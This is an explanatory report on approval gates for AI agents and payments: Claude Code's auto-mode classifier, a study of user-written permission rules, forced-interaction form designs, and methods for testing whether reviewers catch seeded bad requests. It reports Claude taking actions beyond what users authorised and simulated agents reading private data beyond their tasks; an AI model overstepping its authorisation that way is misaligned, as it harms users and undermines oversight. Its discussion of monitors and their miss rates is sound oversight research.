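Anthropic has replaced most of Claude Code's prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which became the default for many users in August 2026. A language model reviews each risky action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous or beyond what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

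In the test with planted commands, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). Testers blocked only six of the commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked to 943 (89.6%). For commands like these, a person who reviews every action in the usual way adds very little to a good automated check.

Auto mode does less well on subtler cases. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond the user's wishes, often because the model misjudged whether something the user had said authorized the action. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

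Users can also write standing rules in advance, but this approach blocked the least overreach in a simulated day of agent actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three groups of people who did not work in software. Seven of the 18 simulated actions went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group was asked to approve every action. For another, a model allowed the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user. The third group wrote rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

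| Measure | Approve each action | Automated check first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Of the 140 rules in the first group, 114 were "ask" rules. In that group, 148 overreaching actions ran, and a person had approved 133 of them.

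The approval rate is high partly because of which actions reached a prompt. People who chose "never" for a category blocked those actions automatically, so those refusals don't count in that row. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, and Yan could not identify the reason. Nineteen of the 35 people in the group also joined after random assignment had ended, but excluding them made the gap slightly larger (25 points).

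The results in the middle column complicate the case for fewer prompts. The automated check removed eight harmless actions and sent all seven overreaching ones to participants, which raised the share of prompts that were overreaching from 39% to 70%. Participants still did not block more of them. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause fatigue, and overreaching actions make up far less than 39% of most real work. Still, the result suggests that a shorter queue won't help someone who cannot tell that an action goes beyond the task.

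Rules protect people only when they settle requests in advance. Every private-data action in the experiment was overreach, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything legitimate, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. Yan suggests that software could learn from repeated decisions and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. Salerno and colleagues caution that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A safer design would propose the rule outside the approval form, at a quiet moment, and list the past actions it would have allowed.

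### Which requests justify forced interaction

The evidence for each remedy comes from a different task, so the rows in this table are not a ranking.

| Remedy | Errors caught | Time | Annoyance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | Helped at first sight; no benefit after heavy repetition | Almost none | Probably low |
| Trace the critical field | 37–55% noticed after 20 repeats, against 15–21% with a plain dialog | About 2.7 s extra after practice | Highest while people are learning |
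| Type the critical field | 73% noticed after heavy repetition, against 14% | Slower than tracing, even with practice | High |
| Re-enter the patient's identity | More than with confirmation alone | Longer than confirmation | Depends on the number of orders |
| Answer a question about reasons | Not tested on approval forms | Depends on the question | Likely to rise with repetition |
| Automated check in place of prompts | 89% of planted commands, against 13.6% for people | Saves time on most actions | Low, except for wrong blocks |
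| Users' own standing rules | Fewer than approving each action | No reliable saving over 18 actions | No reliable difference in ratings |

A few extra seconds of a reviewer's time cost little compared with most serious losses. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is bad and that tracing raises the chance of catching it by 22 percentage points, the difference in the 2019 experiment after twenty pop-ups. If the reviewer's time costs €40 an hour, the extra 2.7 seconds cost €0.03. Tracing then saves money if a bad request would cost more than about €136 (0.03 ÷ (0.001 × 0.22)).

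That calculation seems to justify tracing on almost every payment, but it ignores that people may switch off a gate that annoys them, and then it catches nothing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either turned off permission prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Frequent tracing would also give reviewers enough practice to do it automatically, and the 2019 results suggest that its benefit shrinks with practice.

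Forced interaction therefore suits requests that the reviewer rarely sees, that could cause serious and lasting harm, and that a hard block can't settle. Even a short delay is hard to justify for a routine action that is easy to undo.

Suppose a clerk at the company that buys from Harrow Paper approves 200 payments a day, two of them to accounts that have recently changed. Tracing a field on every payment would take about nine minutes a day and soon become automatic. Tracing it only on those two would take about five seconds a day at a practised speed, but probably longer because the clerk would do it so rarely.

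On those two forms, the clerk should have to identify the source of the confirming telephone number. The form could ask "Where did the phone number come from?" and offer "Company records", "The supplier's email" and "Not shown", in varying order. If the clerk chose "The supplier's email" or "Not shown", the software would hold the payment until someone called a number already on file. It would also hold the payment if the clerk chose "Company records" when the form showed otherwise.

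## Testing whether reviewers notice

The Harrow Paper form is based on evidence from ballots, pop-ups and other tasks, so the company still has to find out whether its own clerks would notice a bad payment. It can give them requests it already knows are good or bad, then count how many bad ones they refuse and how many good ones they approve.

### Writing matched requests

Each bad request in the test needs a matching good request that differs in only one critical field. The designer can reuse the pairs they wrote when choosing the form's fields. In the Harrow Paper pair about the confirming phone number, only the number's source differs, so if clerks refuse the bad payment more often, the source must be the reason. If the amounts differed too, the clerks might have been reacting to those.

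In Rieger and colleagues' luggage test, each bag with a weapon also appeared without it, and the researchers rotated the images so that participants would be less likely to recognise a bag. In a payment test, changing the supplier's name and the amount in both versions would similarly disguise a repeated scenario.

An accidental difference between paired test tasks can give away the answer. *SEAM* (2026), a test for agents that operate computers, uses software to check that paired tasks differ only in the intended sentence. The software also rejects tasks with impossible dates or with files that reveal which version the agent has received. The researchers tested these checks by deliberately introducing faults, and the checks caught them.

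Experts should then confirm that the bad request is worse. For *Tampered ML* (2026), reviewers saw an original research design beside one with a planted flaw, without knowing which was which, and chose which was sounder. After learning about the flaw, they judged whether it was fair and consequential. An accountant from outside the payment test could do the same with each pair. If the accountant can't pick out the bad payment with both forms side by side and plenty of time, a clerk's failure to do so is weak evidence about the layout.

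The test requests that reviewers are expected to approve need checking too. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a test of AI code reviewers that included 69 changes without planted defects. The reviewers objected to some of these changes, and most of their objections were to real weaknesses. A clerk who refuses a supposedly good payment may likewise have found a problem that the tester missed.

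### Changing one feature of the form

Testing a layout requires an evidence-matched comparison, in which two forms contain the same facts and differ only in how they present them. Hossain and colleagues' log and ledger contained the same facts but differed in several features at once. To test position alone, a tester would move the line about the phone number from below the buttons to above them, keeping its wording, size and colour the same. To test emphasis, the tester would leave the line in place and add the amber band.

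Software should randomly assign each clerk to a form, choose at random whether the clerk sees the good or bad twin from each pair, and shuffle the order. Each clerk should see only one twin from a pair, because a clerk who saw both could work out which field was being tested.

Having each clerk use both forms would require fewer people, because it removes differences between clerks from the comparison. But clerks may apply what they learned on one form to the other. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through a programming study. Participants resolved 10 of 36 hidden defects before seeing their results and 18 of 35 afterwards. One said that failing a task made them think "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may also have contributed to the improvement, but withholding all results until the test ends is safer.

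Both groups should also have the same amount of time. In the luggage test by Rieger and colleagues, time pressure made participants worse at finding a weapon and less willing to report one.

A test could show reviewers some bad requests twice, far apart and altered so that the repeat isn't obvious. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, distinguish random misses from those that happen every time a target appears in a particular place in a particular scene. A reviewer who catches a bad request once and misses it once may have had a lapse in attention, but if most reviewers miss it both times, the form or their training probably needs to change.

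### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | How often reviewers refuse bad requests and approve good ones | Why they decided as they did |
| Stated reason | Whether a refusal was about the critical field | Whether people check as carefully as they say |
| Time | How much a form slows people down | Whether they spent the time on the right field |
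| Gaze | Whether someone's eyes rested on a field | Whether they understood it |
| Confidence | Whether people feel less sure when they are wrong | Whether a particular decision is right |

The clerk's decision matters most, but a clerk can refuse a bad payment for an irrelevant reason, so the form can ask for a short explanation after each decision. Someone who doesn't know which layout the clerk used can then check whether the explanation mentions the critical field. In the astrophysics test, an AI reviewer rejected 46 planted defects and named the right defect in 44 of those cases.

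People's descriptions of their own checking are less dependable than logs of what they do. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings about AI answers. Participants reported verifying important or questionable claims more often, but the logs showed no significant increase in direct scrutiny across participants.

Eye tracking can help show why a reviewer missed something. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes Kundel and Nodine's study of radiologists looking for nodules in chest X-rays. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule. In about 25%, they looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure to recognise it. In the other 45%, they looked for longer and still made the wrong decision. Better placement on an approval form might help with the first kind of error, but the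 last kind would need clearer wording or a value to compare.

People can look directly at something large and not notice it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into a lung scan. Of 24 radiologists, 20 did not report it, although 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

People can also notice something without an eye tracker recording a look at it, either because the tracker missed a glance or because they saw it from the corner of the eye. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019), professional airport screeners caught 79% of familiar prohibited items on average, but the tracker recorded a look at only about 71%.

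### Looking, feeling sure and detecting a defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake and colleagues recorded gaze, computer activity, confidence and outcomes together. Their 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch, in the other two. The order of these conditions varied between participants. The instructions warned that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

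One silent-defect task had no usable outcome, which left 71. The table shows how far participants got.

| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All silent-defect tasks | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28.

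In one task, the agent's code was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but didn't. Participants could reveal the error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a total of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example. Participants produced this kind of revealing evidence in 35 tasks, but in 5 of them they did not realise what the evidence on their screen meant.

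Participants were almost as confident when they missed the defect as when they resolved it. In the first round, their average confidence rating was 4.30 out of 5 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. In the second round, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

Gaze was also misleading. Across all the tasks, people's eyes settled on fewer points per minute when they resolved a defect (147) than when they missed one (167). But among the 16 participants who resolved one defect and missed the other, the pattern reversed, with about seven more points per minute in the successful task. The analysis covered eye movements over a whole task. On an approval form, the tester can check more narrowly whether the person looked at the critical field, though the radiology studies show that this measure has limits too.

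Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Longer checking may have helped, but fixing a defect also takes time. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a better indicator of success than their confidence, provided that the researchers compared each person's ratings across their own tasks. The 16 participants with one success and one miss rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on average, in the successful task.

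Participants resolved some defects far more often than others. Only 1 of 12 resolved a defect that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable, while 9 of 12 resolved one about refunds. A test with one bad request could make the same reviewers look incompetent or fairly competent, depending on the request, so an approval test needs many different bad requests as well as many people.

### Separating detection from caution

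Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, and the standard calculations for such tasks show whether a form improves reviewers' judgement or only makes them more suspicious. Refusing a bad request counts as a hit, and refusing a good one as a false alarm. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well reviewers distinguish bad requests from good ones, and zero means they are guessing. The criterion, c, measures their reluctance to refuse, and a positive value means they lean towards approving.

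Reviewers using the ledger in the four-interface experiment refused 91 of 120 bad requests and 17 of 120 good ones, so H is 0.758 and F is 0.142. Their z values are 0.70 and −1.07, so d′ is 1.77 and c is 0.19.

| Form | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Restriction and log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
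| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

From the first form to the last, reviewers discriminated better (d′ rose) and refused more readily (c fell). The fall in c is more certain than the rise in d′. If every decision were independent, the 95% interval for the fall in c would be about 0.30 to 0.84, while the interval for the rise in d′ would be about −0.02 to 1.06, which includes zero.

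These calculations pool the decisions of the 20 people who used each form, which can distort the result because it ignores the differences between them. Suppose half the people in a group each refuse 50% of bad requests and 2.3% of good ones, while the other half each refuse 97.7% and 50%. Everyone has a d′ of 2, but the pooled rates give only 1.28.

Calculating d′ for each person avoids this problem, but it needs more than the six bad and six good requests that each volunteer judged. Anyone who refused all six bad requests would have an infinite z value. The usual correction, which Sterchi and colleagues applied, adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests. With only six bad requests, this adjustment is large, changing six out of six to 6.5 out of 7, or 93%.

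Sterchi and colleagues also found that d′ can fall when people merely become more suspicious. For half of the test, they told screeners to clear a bag only if every object in it looked harmless. Among the 21 screeners who changed their behaviour, hits on familiar items rose from 79% to 90% and false alarms from 9% to 25%. Their d′ fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although they took longer over each bag and looked at the prohibited items about as often as before.

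One explanation is that prohibited items vary more in how suspicious they look than harmless bags do. An alternative measure allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

The slope, s, is the spread of the evidence for good items divided by the spread for bad ones. For X-ray screening, Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with a slope of 0.5 alongside d′. With that slope, d_a for the four forms is 0.72, 1.02, 1.30 and 1.57, a larger improvement than in d′. The interval for the gain from the first form to the last would then be about 0.35 to 1.35, which excludes zero.

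Nobody knows whether a slope of 0.5 suits approval forms. Testers can estimate the slope from confidence ratings, as Sterchi and colleagues did with another 124 screeners. The ratings are therefore useful in the analysis, even though they cannot show whether a particular decision was right.

### How many decisions a comparison needs

To detect a difference in unsafe approvals as large as the one between the log and the ledger, the number of decisions on bad requests that each form needs is approximately

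n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With the log's unsafe approval rate as p₁ (0.325) and the ledger's as p₂ (0.242, or 29 of 120), n is about 455 per form. The experiment had 120 per form, so it had only about a 30% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

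The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but one careless person may approve all six bad requests. To allow for this, the tester multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of bad requests per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's decisions. With m = 6 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the total rises by half to about 683 decisions, or 114 people per form. Asking each person to judge more requests helps less than recruiting more people.

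Showing that a new form does not obstruct good requests may take even more data. If the true approval rate for good requests were 87.5% on both forms, a study would need about 690 independent decisions on good requests per form to have an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than five percentage points.

### What the rates would mean at work

If one request in 1,000 were bad and reviewers performed as they did with the ledger, they would refuse about 142 of the 999 good requests and have a 76% chance of catching the bad one. On average, they would refuse about 187 good requests for every bad one they caught.

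Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a bad request. If each wrong refusal costs €5 to sort out, the 142 cost €710. Reviewing 1,000 requests at 33 seconds each and €40 an hour adds about €370. The gate then saves money only if the average bad request would cost more than about €1,420. A fraudulent payment of €18,400 exceeds that, but many file edits would not.

Clerks who refused 14% of good requests would soon hear complaints, so these rates probably would not last. If reviewers kept the same d′ of 1.77 but refused only 3% of good requests, they would catch 46% of bad ones. Holding d_a constant instead, with a slope of 0.5, gives 62%. In both cases, reviewers would catch fewer bad requests even though they could tell good from bad as well as before. Bad requests would also be rare, unlike in the experiment, where half were bad, and this would push reviewers to approve more.

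The volunteers also had no money or data at stake, and their sessions lasted about 20 minutes. One programmer in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said the tasks "felt low stakes", so they had put in less effort. Professional reviewers might do better because they know their suppliers and could lose their jobs over a mistake, or they might do worse after months of routine approvals.

Experienced people develop shortcuts that a short experiment may not reveal. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, and the researchers concluded that developers choose efficient rather than perfect oversight.

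Laboratory participants can't switch off the form, so a study can overstate how many bad requests would be caught in real use. If reviewers catch 76% of the bad requests shown on the form, but a third of all bad requests reach users who have disabled it, the overall catch rate is about 51%.

### Seeded violations

A company can measure how well reviewers catch problems in real work by using seeded violations, which are harmless test requests that reviewers should refuse. Airports have long done something similar with threat image projection, where software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags. Screeners learn immediately whether an object they reported was a test. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, with these tests screeners also see threats more often and get feedback they would otherwise lack.

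*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million tests in which software added an image of a threat to a bag's scan. The tests covered 2.9% of bags and were taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals need at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 tests. When most screeners caught more than 90% of the threats, telling them apart took even more tests.

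The scores also predicted who would catch real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle through. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 46% higher odds of catching the auditor's item. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the real items, so a score of 90% does not mean someone would catch 90% of real threats. The data also lacked a usable false-alarm rate.

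*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing AI companies' internal reviewers in the same way. These reviewers check agent activity after AI monitors have filtered it, and no company has published such a test. Pistillo and colleagues would plant flaws in the activity before it reaches the monitors, then count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. They caution that reviewers who suspect a test may be more alert than usual.

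A seeded payment must never send money, even if the clerk approves it. For the Harrow Paper form, the following safeguards would help:

1. The trusted gateway creates the request and draws the form with its usual software. The agent plays no part.
2. The gateway's private record marks the request as a test, and the payment software rejects anything with that mark.
3. The stored request contains no usable payment instruction, so nothing can run if the mark gets lost.
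4. Approving a test cannot create or extend a standing permission.
5. The clerk learns the result immediately, before anyone calls the supplier or reports a fraud. If the test temporarily replaced a real request, that request returns for a fresh review.
6. Before the tests begin, staff approve every seeded request on a separate system and confirm that nothing leaves it. They also disable each barrier in turn to check that the other works.

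Clerks should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. A clerk who approves 200 payments a day and sees one test per 100 would need 50 working days to complete 100 tests. In smaller teams, judging the form by everyone's combined results makes more sense than ranking individuals. Someone should also recheck a sample of refused real requests to estimate how many should have been approved.

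Occasional covert tests can check the steps before the form. An auditor might email false bank details to the accounts department to see whether anyone stops the change, with a hard block on the account in case nobody does.

### Acceptance criteria

The company should set its pass marks before it sees the results, with stricter ones for harms that would cost more.

| Criterion | Evidence to ask for |
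|---|---|
| The gate stops actions | Attempts to run an action without approval, or to change it after approval, all fail |
| Reviewers catch each serious harm | A separate catch rate for each harm, because an average can hide one that almost everyone misses |
| The result is not luck | A 95% confidence interval that lies wholly above the minimum catch rate |
| Reviewers refuse for the right reason | Most explanations name the critical field |
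| Good requests get through | The number of good requests refused per month, at the real volume |
| People add to the automatic checks | Bad requests that the software allowed and a reviewer refused |
| Detection lasts | Seeded tests after months of normal use, with few bad requests |
| Errors on the form do not mislead people | Tests with wrong or incomplete consequence statements |
| People use the gate | The share of actions that run with approval switched off |

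The company might want 95% confidence that clerks catch at least 90% of payments confirmed through a supplier's own email. This takes 29 independent seeded requests if clerks miss none, or 46 if they miss one. If clerks keep failing, the company should replace this part of the review with a hard block, because its software already records where the phone number came from.
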